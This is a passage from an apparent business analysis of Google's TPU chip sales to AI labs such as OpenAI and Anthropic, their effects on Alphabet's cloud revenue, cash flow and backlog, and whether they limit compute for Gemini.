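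A large order from OpenAI would also make Google less dependent on Anthropic. If a backlog of $150 billion included $122 billion from Anthropic, another $35 billion from OpenAI would reduce Anthropic's share from 81% to 66%. The benefit would be limited because Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same market. If businesses spent less on AI than both companies expect, both might struggle to pay at the same time. Orders from a bank or a trading firm would protect Google better against that risk, but they would be far smaller.

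OpenAI's order could also persuade other companies that TPUs are a realistic choice. Anthropic's use of TPUs is weaker evidence because Google is an investor in Anthropic, and some of Anthropic's engineers used to work on Google's compilers. OpenAI built its models on Nvidia's chips and has Nvidia as an investor. If OpenAI moved a frontier model to TPUs, other Nvidia customers would have reason to think the software obstacles were manageable.

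But few companies could copy OpenAI, which can pay specialists to write kernels for each chip. A company with 20 AI engineers would learn more from seeing a similar company run ordinary PyTorch code on TPUs without rewriting it.

Other buyers will also look at how OpenAI uses the chips. A contract to run a small, older model on a few thousand TPUs would be little more than a test. Training OpenAI's next flagship model on them would be much stronger evidence, but the result might not be public until 2028.

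### What limits production

Google can't expand TPU production on its own. TSMC makes the processor on a silicon wafer, while memory companies make thin memory chips and stack them into blocks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC or another company then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base, because ordinary circuit boards can't carry data between them fast enough. This step is called advanced packaging. A shortage at any stage limits the supply of finished chips, even if the other stages have spare capacity.

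Nvidia's GPUs need the same kind of memory and packaging as Google's TPUs. TSMC doesn't publish how much of its packaging capacity each customer has reserved, and the total changes as it builds new lines. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $279 billion, more than twice Google's expected yearly sales of TPU systems. Those commitments cover several years and many kinds of parts, but they show how much Nvidia can commit in advance. Google has to match them with its own money or firm orders from customers.

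Three TPU 8i inference chips use as much memory as four TPU 8t training chips. If memory is scarce, Google can therefore make fewer TPUs in total when most customers want them for inference.

Broadcom, Google's main design partner, has committed to designing and supplying future generations of TPU through 2031, Tom's Hardware reports. This gives customers some assurance that they can keep buying compatible chips, but doesn't guarantee manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

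Computing power still seemed scarce in the autumn of 2026, since Anthropic was paying extra to get it quickly. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. One of the two main reasons it gave was $5.0 billion of compute obtained at short notice, and it said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its longer contracts.

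Lead times are also long. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If OpenAI needed as long, TPUs ordered at the time of the report would be working between October 2027 and April 2028. OpenAI could get them sooner only if Google had spare chips or reserved production, and OpenAI or a partner had a building ready.

Electricity may be the hardest part to arrange. The 3.5 GW for Anthropic is more than the output of three large nuclear reactors. According to Global Data Center Hub, power is the main limit on Anthropic's expansion. Some of Anthropic's contracts for power and buildings last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, and require it to keep paying even if it uses less. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power stations, with no cap on what Anthropic might pay for fuel.

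These long contracts could help Google compete. The buildings will outlast several generations of chips, and Anthropic can commit to a building before choosing the chips because it already runs its models on TPUs, Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and Amazon's Trainium. When the first five-year leases end, Google and Nvidia will both be able to compete for sites that already have power.

### How Nvidia has responded

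Nvidia's shares fell in November 2025 after The Information reported that Meta was considering a large purchase of TPUs. Nvidia responded on X that it was "delighted by Google's success", but that its own products were "a generation ahead of the industry". It also argued that GPUs are more versatile than chips designed for particular AI tasks.

The argument about versatility is sound for a cloud company that doesn't know what its customers will run next year. Versatility matters less to a frontier lab, which knows which models it needs to run and has the resources to adapt them to a particular chip. Anthropic has since ordered 3.5 GW of TPUs, so it evidently didn't regard Nvidia's lead as decisive.

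Nvidia's results show no sign that TPUs have forced it to cut prices. It kept about 56% of its revenue as profit in the latest quarter, the same as a year earlier, when it earned $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion. This is an imperfect measure of pricing because profit includes gains on shares Nvidia owns in other companies, but a large discount would still have been hard to hide. The quarter ended before the news about OpenAI came out, so the results can't show how Nvidia will react to it.

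During a shortage, Nvidia could lose an order to Google without having to lower its prices, because another customer would buy the chips. TPUs may still have limited how much Nvidia could raise its prices. Price cuts would become more likely if TSMC and the memory makers caught up with demand, because Google and Nvidia would then have to compete for customers who could buy from either.

For now, Nvidia competes mainly with its money and credit, as it did with its investment in OpenAI and its guarantee in Ohio. Broadcom does much the same for TPUs at Anthropic through its notes and guarantee, on a smaller scale. Chip suppliers that want the largest AI companies as customers increasingly have to help them pay, and Nvidia, which earns $65 billion a quarter, can afford to do so for longer than Broadcom.

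## What do chip sales do to Google's cloud revenue, profit and cash?

Chip sales are raising Google's cloud revenue and profit, but in 2026 they have also tied up cash, because Google pays for parts before its customers pay for finished systems. Alphabet published its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, the day after the first report of the OpenAI plan. The quarter ended on 30 September, so the results almost certainly include nothing from the planned purchase, but they give a good idea of how a large order would affect Google's accounts.

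### The third quarter of 2026

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Google Cloud operating income | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Google Cloud operating margin | 23.7% | 36.2% |
| Alphabet's operating cash flow | $48.4 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Alphabet's capital expenditure | $24.0 billion | $51.4 billion |
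| Alphabet's free cash flow | $24.5 billion | −$9.1 billion |

The cloud business doubled its revenue and tripled its profit, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But Alphabet as a whole spent more cash than it took in. Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres. Alphabet's was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first time it had been negative in its 22 years as a public company, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026).

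Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares to cover the gap, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company bought back none of its own stock.

Alphabet gave no figure for TPU system sales, calling them only "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth". According to Haranas, Kurian told investors that Google Cloud Platform, the main cloud service, brought in the vast majority of revenue, and that growth without TPU systems was "very, very strong". Very different amounts of TPU system sales would fit that description, as the table shows. The table assumes that Google sold no TPU systems in the same quarter of 2025.

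| If TPU system sales were | Share of the cloud's revenue growth | Cloud growth without them |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6% | 96% |
| $3 billion | 19% | 83% |
| $5 billion | 32% | 70% |

Analysts' estimates suggest a figure in the upper half of this range. Kan and colleagues put sales at $1.2 billion in the second quarter. In August, Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak expected Google to sell 0.3 GW of TPU systems in the second half of the year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Nowak forecasts sales of $84 billion for 3.2 GW in 2027, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 0.3 GW would bring in about $8 billion, or $4 billion a quarter if deliveries were even.

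Any of these amounts would fit Ashkenazi's forecast that most of the revenue from agreed TPU sales would arrive in 2027. Sales of $3 billion would be almost a fifth of Google Cloud's growth in the quarter, but only 2% of the $150 billion of TPU contracts that Kan and colleagues estimate Google has signed.

### How a sale and a rental look in the accounts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of TPU systems costs Google $20 billion. If Google sells it for $30 billion, it books the full $30 billion as revenue on delivery and makes a $10 billion profit.

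If Google rents out the same systems for five years at $9 billion a year, it makes a profit of $3 billion a year, or $15 billion in total. That is after subtracting $2 billion a year in running costs and $4 billion a year in depreciation, which spreads the original $20 billion over the five years.

| | Profit from selling | Cash from selling | Profit from renting | Cash from renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
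| Before delivery | 0 | −$20 billion | 0 | −$20 billion |
| Year 1 | $10 billion | +$30 billion | $3 billion | +$7 billion |
| Year 2 | 0 | 0 | $3 billion | +$7 billion |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | $3 billion | +$7 billion |
| Year 4 | 0 | 0 | $3 billion | +$7 billion |
| Year 5 | 0 | 0 | $3 billion | +$7 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | +$10 billion | $15 billion | +$15 billion |

Selling the chips brings in more than three times as much revenue in the first year as renting them out, but nothing afterwards. To keep revenue level, Google needs another $30 billion order the next year. If it rents out the first batch and then a second, the rent from both doubles revenue to $18 billion. A surge of TPU sales in 2027 could therefore make the cloud business appear to grow very fast, then stall in 2028 unless new orders were at least as large.

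Google spends $20 billion at the start whether it sells the systems or rents them out. Systems that it keeps count as capital expenditure, while those it plans to sell count as inventory, and buying inventory lowers operating cash flow. Free cash flow falls by the same amount either way. With a sale, it recovers as soon as the buyer pays, whereas rent takes until the third year to cover the outlay.

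Renting earns $5 billion more in total, but the money arrives later. If Google can earn more than about 5.4% a year on its cash, $30 billion on delivery is worth more than five yearly payments of $7 billion. But the rent in this example is low. If TPUs earned back their cost in 16 months, as in the earlier illustration based on Kurian's remarks, the rent would be $15 billion a year and renting would be much better.

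Google also takes less risk by selling the chips than by renting them out. If a rental customer goes bankrupt after two years and nobody else wants the chips, Google has collected only $14 billion of the $20 billion it spent, a $6 billion shortfall. If it had sold the systems, it would have its $10 billion profit, and the buyer would own the outdated or idle machines. This holds only if the buyer has paid in full and Google has not guaranteed any of the buyer's debts.

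Chip sales may lower the cloud's profit margin while raising its profit. In July, Alphabet's management expected TPU sales to put some short-term pressure on the margin, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Nowak assumes a gross margin of 30%, which is the profit before overheads such as research and marketing. If Google had made an extra $21 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, a quarter of Nowak's 2027 forecast, the cloud's profit would have risen from $11.1 billion to as much as $17.4 billion, and its margin would have fallen from 36% to about 34%.

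The margin could also fall for reasons unrelated to chip sales. Management expected it to shrink in the fourth quarter because Google planned to use more computing capacity from other companies, according to NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October call. Depreciation also rose 49% in a year, to $8.4 billion in the third quarter. Capital expenditure rose 114%, so much of the cost of the new equipment has yet to reach the profit figures. Google does not depreciate the systems it sells.

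### What the backlog includes

When a customer signs a $30 billion order for TPU systems, Google's backlog of signed contracts rises by $30 billion, but its revenue doesn't change yet. Google records the revenue as it delivers the systems, and the backlog falls by the same amount.

Google Cloud's backlog more than tripled in a year. It was $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and $240 billion in the fourth, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). On its April call, Alphabet announced direct TPU sales and reported that the backlog had nearly doubled in three months, to over $460 billion. The backlog has grown more slowly since then, to $514 billion in June and $561 billion in September.

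Alphabet's quarterly filing gives a slightly higher total of $567.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That figure covers all of Alphabet, while the $561 billion Ashkenazi gave on the call covers only the cloud business. The $6.7 billion difference presumably comes from contracts in other parts of the company.

Google expects to recognize slightly more than 55% of its cloud backlog as revenue within 24 months. That is about $309 billion, or an average of $39 billion a quarter, about 25% more than the cloud business's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. New contracts and pay-as-you-go customers would add to that revenue.

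Neither total is likely to include the TPU purchase that OpenAI is reportedly planning, because both cover only contracts signed by 30 September and the purchase was still a plan in late October. The backlog would, however, include the unused part of any guaranteed minimum in OpenAI's 2025 cloud contract. It might also include Google's agreement with Oracle, if the companies signed it at least four weeks before they announced it, and some of Oracle's TPUs may be for OpenAI.

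If OpenAI signs by the end of December, its order will first appear in the year-end backlog, which Alphabet will probably publish in early February 2027. The order may be hard to recognise there. At Google's estimated price of $35 billion per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt order would be large compared with the $47 billion by which the backlog grew in the third quarter, but a few other big contracts could increase the backlog by as much. Alphabet's filing identifies the Crux AI contract, perhaps because Google owns a minority stake in that company, but that reason would not apply to OpenAI.

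### Parts that Google has bought but not yet sold

Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Rijo notes that the earnings release doesn't explain the increase, but Alphabet said on its earnings call that Google buys components and builds up stock, then collects most of its money after delivering the systems. According to NetEase, Kurian told investors that all the TPU inventory was matched to signed contracts.

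If the whole $10.9 billion increase in inventory is TPU hardware, and Google sells it at a 30% gross margin, it will bring in about $15.5 billion when Google delivers it. Revenue could be higher, since some of the inventory may be components for systems that still need other expensive parts. The $15.5 billion is about twice what Nowak expected Google to sell in the second half of 2026, so much of the inventory is probably for delivery in 2027, which fits Ashkenazi's forecast.

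Inventory was a fairly small part of the reason Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter. It absorbed $3.2 billion, and Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software. Without these two items, free cash flow would still have been about $0.7 billion below zero. The main cause was capital expenditure, which was $27.4 billion higher than a year earlier. Chip sales may also have tied up cash in unpaid bills. Customers owed Alphabet $3.9 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start, though some of that could be for advertising.

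A signed contract protects Google against making systems that nobody has ordered, but it offers less protection if the customer runs out of money before delivery. Google could then use the TPUs in its own data centres or sell them to someone else, which few manufacturers can do with custom orders. Systems built for a particular customer's building might need changes, but Google could still use the chips in them.

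An order from OpenAI would require Google to hold much more inventory. If one gigawatt sells for $35 billion at a 32% margin, it costs Google about $24 billion, more than twice the increase in inventory so far in 2026. Delivering in four equal batches would reduce the amount tied up at any one time to about $6 billion, provided OpenAI paid for each batch before Google bought parts for the next. OpenAI could also pay a deposit. Alphabet's deferred revenue, money received for things it has yet to deliver, rose by $2.6 billion in the quarter, so some customers already pay in advance.

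### Guarantees for other companies' buildings

Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for data centres and power equipment owned by other companies, according to Rijo. If a tenant in one of these data centres stops paying, Google has to cover the bills, much as Nvidia would for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. Nvidia's guarantees have a similar limit, $105 billion, but they all depend on one tenant.

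Google should expect to pay far less than the $98.5 billion, because it pays only if the tenants don't. But a guarantee can expose Google to some of the risk it avoids by selling its chips. Suppose Google earns $10 billion by selling TPU systems to an AI company and guarantees $8 billion of the rent on the building that houses them. If the company fails before paying any rent and no other tenant replaces it, Google keeps only $2 billion. The loss would be smaller if Google could take over the building, which it might welcome while it is short of space.

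The filing lists $924.4 billion of commitments to buy from suppliers, 1.6 times the entire backlog, and another $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet started. The purchase commitments cover items that include chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Google will use many of these purchases for its own services, such as Search and Gemini, so the backlog does not have to cover them all. But Google would still owe its suppliers if a large cloud customer failed to pay.

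### Why the shares fell

Alphabet's shares fell by about 12% on 29 October, the day after it reported its results, wiping out more than $500 billion of market value, according to ServerNews. Alphabet had missed analysts' forecasts for both revenue and earnings for the first time in almost four years (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*).

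| | Analysts' forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet revenue | $128.2 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Alphabet operating income | $43.2 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.02 | $2.67 |
| Free cash flow | $2.7 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $55.1 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Search revenue | $65.0 billion | $63.4 billion |
| Google Cloud revenue | $29.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
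| Google Cloud operating income | $9.8 billion | $11.1 billion |

The cloud business, which includes TPU sales, did better than analysts expected. Search was the bigger disappointment, with revenue growth slowing from 17% in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) to 12% in the third, even though the number of searches rose at the fastest rate in five years. Management attributed part of the slowdown to AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, which is growing fast but so far earns less per query.

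Chip sales probably contributed to the cash shortfall. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $3.7 billion less than analysts expected, yet its free cash flow was $11.8 billion below their forecasts. Its operations must therefore have brought in about $15.5 billion less cash than the forecasts implied. The inventory build-up and the Android fine together could explain up to $8.4 billion of that gap, though some analysts may already have included the fine in their forecasts.

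Net income fell by 24%, mainly because Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in other companies, after gaining $10.7 billion on them a year earlier. That swing is a poor measure of how well Google is running its business. Investors were probably more concerned about future spending. To meet its 2026 plan, Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Wheatley reports that Ashkenazi also repeated a plan to spend over $300 billion in 2027, although NetEase mentions only a significant increase in its account of the call.

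Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told Wheatley that AI costs had until now hurt only Alphabet's cash flow but were starting to reduce its profits. Profits were lower only in comparison with analysts' expectations, since operating income grew by 30%, faster than revenue. Monteiro's warning is more convincing for 2027, when depreciation on the new equipment will be much higher.

The fall in the share price is also poor evidence of what investors thought of the OpenAI plan. The news had been public for a day when Alphabet published its results, which gave investors several larger worries.

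### Dependence on a few AI labs

Optimists expect TPU sales to grow quickly into a major business. Nowak forecasts $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. Counting $4 billion for the last quarter of 2026, all of 2027 and three-quarters of the 2028 figure, sales would total about $170 billion in the two years to September 2028. Google is thought to have signed $150 billion of TPU contracts already, so it would need only modest new orders to meet the forecast for those two years. Management also expects the return on its whole investment programme to be well above the cost of funding it.

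Much of this revenue would come from a few AI labs, which is a concern. Anthropic's original minimum of $114.5 billion for Google Cloud is about a fifth of the cloud backlog. If the backlog also includes all of Anthropic's TPU systems, estimated at $122 billion, the share rises to about two-fifths.

AI labs also depend on outside investors for much of what they spend. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, almost four times its 2025 revenue. If investors became less willing to fund the labs, several of Google's largest customers could cut their spending at once. Google could take back the chips it rents to them, but other companies would also want fewer chips then, so Google's spare chips would be worth less.

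Google's investments in its customers make its results harder to judge. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which then spends the money on Google's cloud. Google books $10 billion of revenue and counts the payments in its free cash flow, but the investment doesn't reduce free cash flow because buying shares isn't capital expenditure. Google now owns shares that may become valuable, but it has received no new cash from outside. This applies to Google's investment in Anthropic, though Anthropic also has many other investors and billions in revenue from customers.

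OpenAI's money would come from elsewhere. Some might come from Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI and could end up helping to pay for Google's competing chips. But selling to OpenAI would probably not reduce Google's overall dependence on outside funding, because OpenAI relies on investors even more heavily than Anthropic does. The terms of payment would therefore matter as much as the size of the order. If OpenAI paid in full on delivery, Google would have its money whatever happened to OpenAI afterwards. Google would be taking on a competitor's credit risk if it had to guarantee OpenAI's leases or wait for payment.

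## Does selling chips hold Gemini back?

Selling and renting out TPUs probably leaves Gemini with less compute than it could use, but it has not stopped Google from building a frontier model. In August 2026, Kan and colleagues said Gemini had no chance of catching up with the best models, but within three months a Gemini model led an independent ranking. However, in 2027 Google will deliver most of the TPU systems it has agreed to sell, so the sales could hurt the next generation of Gemini more than this one.

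### The queue for TPUs

Google's own AI researchers have to wait for its chips, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). Google's search and cloud divisions want the chips too. Current and former employees said in the article that they sometimes felt they were losing computing power to paying customers.

Andrew Dai, a researcher in Google's AI lab, left because he concluded that Google would not give him enough compute to build AI that understood images better. In the summer of 2025, while still at Google, he had photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, but neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He founded a startup, Elorian, to build better image understanding.

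Customers were probably not Dai's main obstacle. He and others said that compute went mostly to high-priority projects, such as improving Gemini. Dai also recalled that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people gave up their work as a result. That was a year before Anthropic agreed to take up to a million TPUs. In both examples, other research lost chips to Gemini, so neither shows customers taking chips from Gemini.

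Gemini could still suffer later, because today's side projects can become part of a future model. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has said researchers need many chips to test new ideas at a large enough scale, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only a large experiment can show whether it does. Dai said researchers now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini if they want more compute. That helps the next model but may make the one after it worse.

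One complaint in Bloomberg's article concerned Gemini directly. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on the model, felt Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the later training that refines a model's skills. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, left in 2024 to found Reflection AI because they believed in reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers. They disagreed with Google about how to divide Gemini's compute, so a larger supply might not have settled the dispute.

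Outside customers have contracts, which gives them an advantage over Google's researchers. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites an August CNBC report that Google divides its capacity years in advance among research teams, its own products and cloud customers, but that priorities can shift with little notice. If Google runs short, it can take chips from a research team much more easily than from Anthropic. Dai said that as a founder he valued knowing that nobody can take away compute his company has paid for.

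### Did researchers leave because of it?

CNBC linked the shortage of chips to a series of departures from Google DeepMind. Some researchers were frustrated because they couldn't get chips for ambitious projects, while Google Cloud sold the same chips to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's summary of CNBC's report, *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*.

Gemini lost three of its leaders in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI in June. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his startup's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a founder of the TPU programme, left with Oriol Vinyals and two other senior researchers to start a company, Discovery Loop. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes,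 had already left for Anthropic.

Compute may have played a part in the departures, but employees gave other reasons too. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former staff said people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some also disliked the lab's shift from open-ended science to products. *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (Axios, 2026) also attributed part of Google's trouble to morale.

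Anna Goldie's experience also suggests that access to chips doesn't always decide whether researchers stay. Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that Google offered her more compute to stay, but she left anyway to co-found Ricursive Intelligence. She found about as much compute outside Google, and no longer had to ask for permission "like 10 layers above me". Her complaint was about bureaucracy, which CNBC also blamed.

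The departures have not shrunk the lab. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff through public information, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost in 2025. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the past year joined Anthropic.

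DeepMind probably has more specialists in language and multimodal models than it did a year ago, though few new hires could replace someone like Shazeer. Zeki also reports a net loss of expertise in these models, Nolan writes, because specialists in them made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But the two groups differ in size. If DeepMind hired 200 people for every 100 it lost, about 31 of the new arrivals were such specialists, compared with 19 of the leavers.

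### The case that Google has sold too much

Kan and colleagues estimate that Anthropic will buy more than 20% of the TPUs that Google's suppliers ship to everyone, including Google, from July 2026 to December 2027. Their forecasts of Anthropic's purchases and of total shipments both come from the Accelerator Model, a paid product of their firm, SemiAnalysis. It predicts how many AI chips of each type suppliers will make each quarter until 2030 and who will get them.

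SemiAnalysis says it traces chips from the factories through the supply chain and data centres to the AI labs. Broadcom has disclosed an order of about 3.5 GW, which provides a partial check on Anthropic's side of the estimate. There is no similar public figure for total TPU production, so outsiders can't check the share.

Estimates of Anthropic's share of TPUs are sensitive to total shipments and delivery dates. In an invented example where suppliers ship 10 million TPUs and 2.2 million go to Anthropic, its share is 22%. If they ship 12 million and Anthropic still gets 2.2 million, its share falls to 18%. If they ship 10 million but a quarter of Anthropic's chips arrive after 2027, and Google uses those chips elsewhere in the meantime, its share falls to 16.5%. Kan and colleagues published their estimate five weeks into the 18 months it covers, so almost all of it was a forecast.

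The estimate also understates how many TPUs go to Gemini's competitors. It leaves out the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic was already renting from Google Cloud and the many more that Google has promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta. The Next Web reports that Google's agreement to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic includes 5 GW of TPU capacity over five years, separate from the 3.5 GW through Broadcom.

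But even an exact count of the chips Google sells would not show how many fewer are left for Gemini. Suppose that of every 100 new TPUs, Google sells 20 directly to Anthropic, rents 30 to customers, uses 30 for its own products and gives 20 to Google DeepMind. The table shows how many DeepMind would have if Google cancelled the direct sales.

| What Google does with the 20 TPUs | DeepMind's TPUs | Change |
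|---|---|---|
| Gives them all to DeepMind | 40 | +100% |
| Divides them in proportion among the other three uses | 25 | +25% |
| Doesn't order them, because it had no other reason to | 20 | None |

Kan and colleagues don't say which of these they expect. They blame Gemini's troubles mainly on a slow, bureaucratic and timid culture, but also point to the loss of researchers who specialised in reinforcement learning. They see the chip sales as a sign that Google's leaders never fully believed in the race to build the most powerful AI. If they are right about the culture, Gemini could struggle even with all the chips it wanted.

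### Does putting the frontier first protect Gemini?

Pichai says Gemini gets its chips before anyone else. Haranas reports that he told investors in July that Google's "first priority" was to allocate enough compute to compete at the frontier. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that he repeated this in an October podcast interview, calling it "non-negotiable".

Google's CEO also said in October that the cloud business was constantly giving up short-term revenue to support frontier research, according to 龙's Chinese account of the interview, *谷歌CEO最新访谈* ("Google CEO's latest interview"). EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) describes this as DeepMind having first claim on Google's compute.

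DeepMind can have first claim on Google's compute even if Google has sold too much, because that claim covers only compute Google has not already promised to somebody else. If Google has 100 units of compute and has committed 40 to customers under long contracts, DeepMind gets first choice of the other 60. If DeepMind needs 70, it will be 10 units short even if the cloud business gives up every remaining sale.

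Google also has to commit chips to customers before it knows how many Gemini will need. Pichai said that Google plans its compute two to three years ahead, and that decisions he made in 2024 determined what it had in October 2026. He said everyone now wished they had planned for twice as much. If Google underestimated its own needs by that much, it would have been better off keeping more of its chips, even if selling them seemed sensible when it signed the contracts.

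Pichai's other argument is that putting TPUs in other companies' buildings leaves Google more room for Gemini. Whether this helps depends on what Google is short of. A working TPU needs a chip with its memory, but it also needs space in a building with power. The amount of compute Google can run is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

- the chips it can get, minus the chips it sells
- the chips its buildings can hold and power.

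The table measures both in gigawatts, again with invented numbers.

| Chips Google can get | Room in its buildings | Chips it sells | Compute left for Google | Lost because of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In the first row, Google sells only chips it has no room for, so Gemini loses nothing. In the second, Google also sells some chips it has room for. In the third, it has room to spare, so it could have used every chip it sells. Selling chips to a customer with its own data center saves Google space and electricity, but uses as much memory and factory capacity as keeping them.

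Google appears to be short of both chips and places to run them. Its agreement with Oracle and its venture with Blackstone suggest that it lacks space and power. But Hassabis has blamed "a few suppliers of a few key components", and The Next Web names high-bandwidth memory as the component most often cited. Which shortage is worse can change from one quarter to the next, for instance when a new building opens before its chips arrive.

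Even where Google is short of buildings, selling TPUs may still hold Gemini back. Google planned to use more compute from other companies in late 2026, so it can evidently run its own work in buildings it doesn't own. It could in principle have put some of the sold TPUs in those buildings and used them for Gemini. That would have cost money instead of bringing it in, but the possibility means Google is partly choosing to do without the compute.

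Profit from the sales could help Gemini. If a gigawatt of TPU systems costs Google about $24 billion to supply and earns it about $11 billion in profit, selling one gigawatt pays for the hardware in nearly half a gigawatt for Google's own use. This helps because Google is spending more cash than it brings in. But when suppliers are sold out, Google can't use the profit to buy more chips until later, which leaves Gemini with fewer chips in the meantime.

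Pichai also argued in October that some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient methods. That is plausible for small shortages, but less so for a three-month pause that leads people to abandon their projects.

### Gemini's position since August

Gemini's standing has changed quickly.

| Date | Gemini's position |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 briefly overtakes its rivals |
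| August 2026 | Google has delayed its next flagship; Kan and colleagues put Gemini eighth or ninth |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon leads the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points |
| Late November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon ranks third |

Google knew it was behind. At a meeting in April, co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), which carried reporting by Reuters. *Google is not losing the AI race* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pichai conceded on the July earnings call that Google needed to improve at coding. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding. The people who told Reuters about the delay did not blame a shortage of chips, though with more chips Google could have run more experiments to find a solution.

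Kan and colleagues wrote in August that they didn't expect Gemini 4 to reverse the decline, but they were wrong. According to NetEase, Pichai announced on 28 October that Gemini 4 Carbon had come first on the latest index from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models.

Google's lead was short and somewhat limited. It first offered Carbon only to selected cybersecurity specialists, while the US government was testing it. By late November, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task, so Google had made progress on the weakness Pichai admitted in July.

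Two other warnings from Kan and colleagues have also held up poorly. They thought Meta and SpaceXAI would both probably overtake Google by the end of 2026, but neither had by late November. They also noted that growth in direct use of Gemini's programming interface had slowed from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second, but it rose to 40% in the third, even before Gemini 4 came out.

Google's account of Gemini 4 can support either side. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google credited the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon, the first model in the series, to more compute and organisational investment. Google evidently found more compute for Gemini while supplying its competitors. But if extra compute improved Argon, some of the chips that went to customers might have improved it further.

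A shortage can also hurt Gemini after Google has trained a model. Customers used almost 25 trillion tokens on Argon in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as on Gemini 3. Argon's use averaged about 5.8 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of the rate for all direct use of Gemini's programming interface in the second quarter, although the two counts may not cover the same uses. Pichai said Google was short of capacity to serve this demand. Use of Argon on Google's developer platform still grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3 had, despite the limited compute.

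These figures show that the launch succeeded despite the shortage. They don't measure how many customers Google turned away or slowed down, or how many of those customers used Claude instead, which may have been running on Google's TPUs.

### Why the rankings can't settle it

Google had barely begun selling chips directly when it was training Gemini 4. It is thought to have sold $1.2 billion of TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, which is about 34 MW at $35 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* said that its 2025 agreement with Google would bring "well over a gigawatt" into use in 2026. If outside customers held Gemini 4 back, they did so mainly by renting chips.

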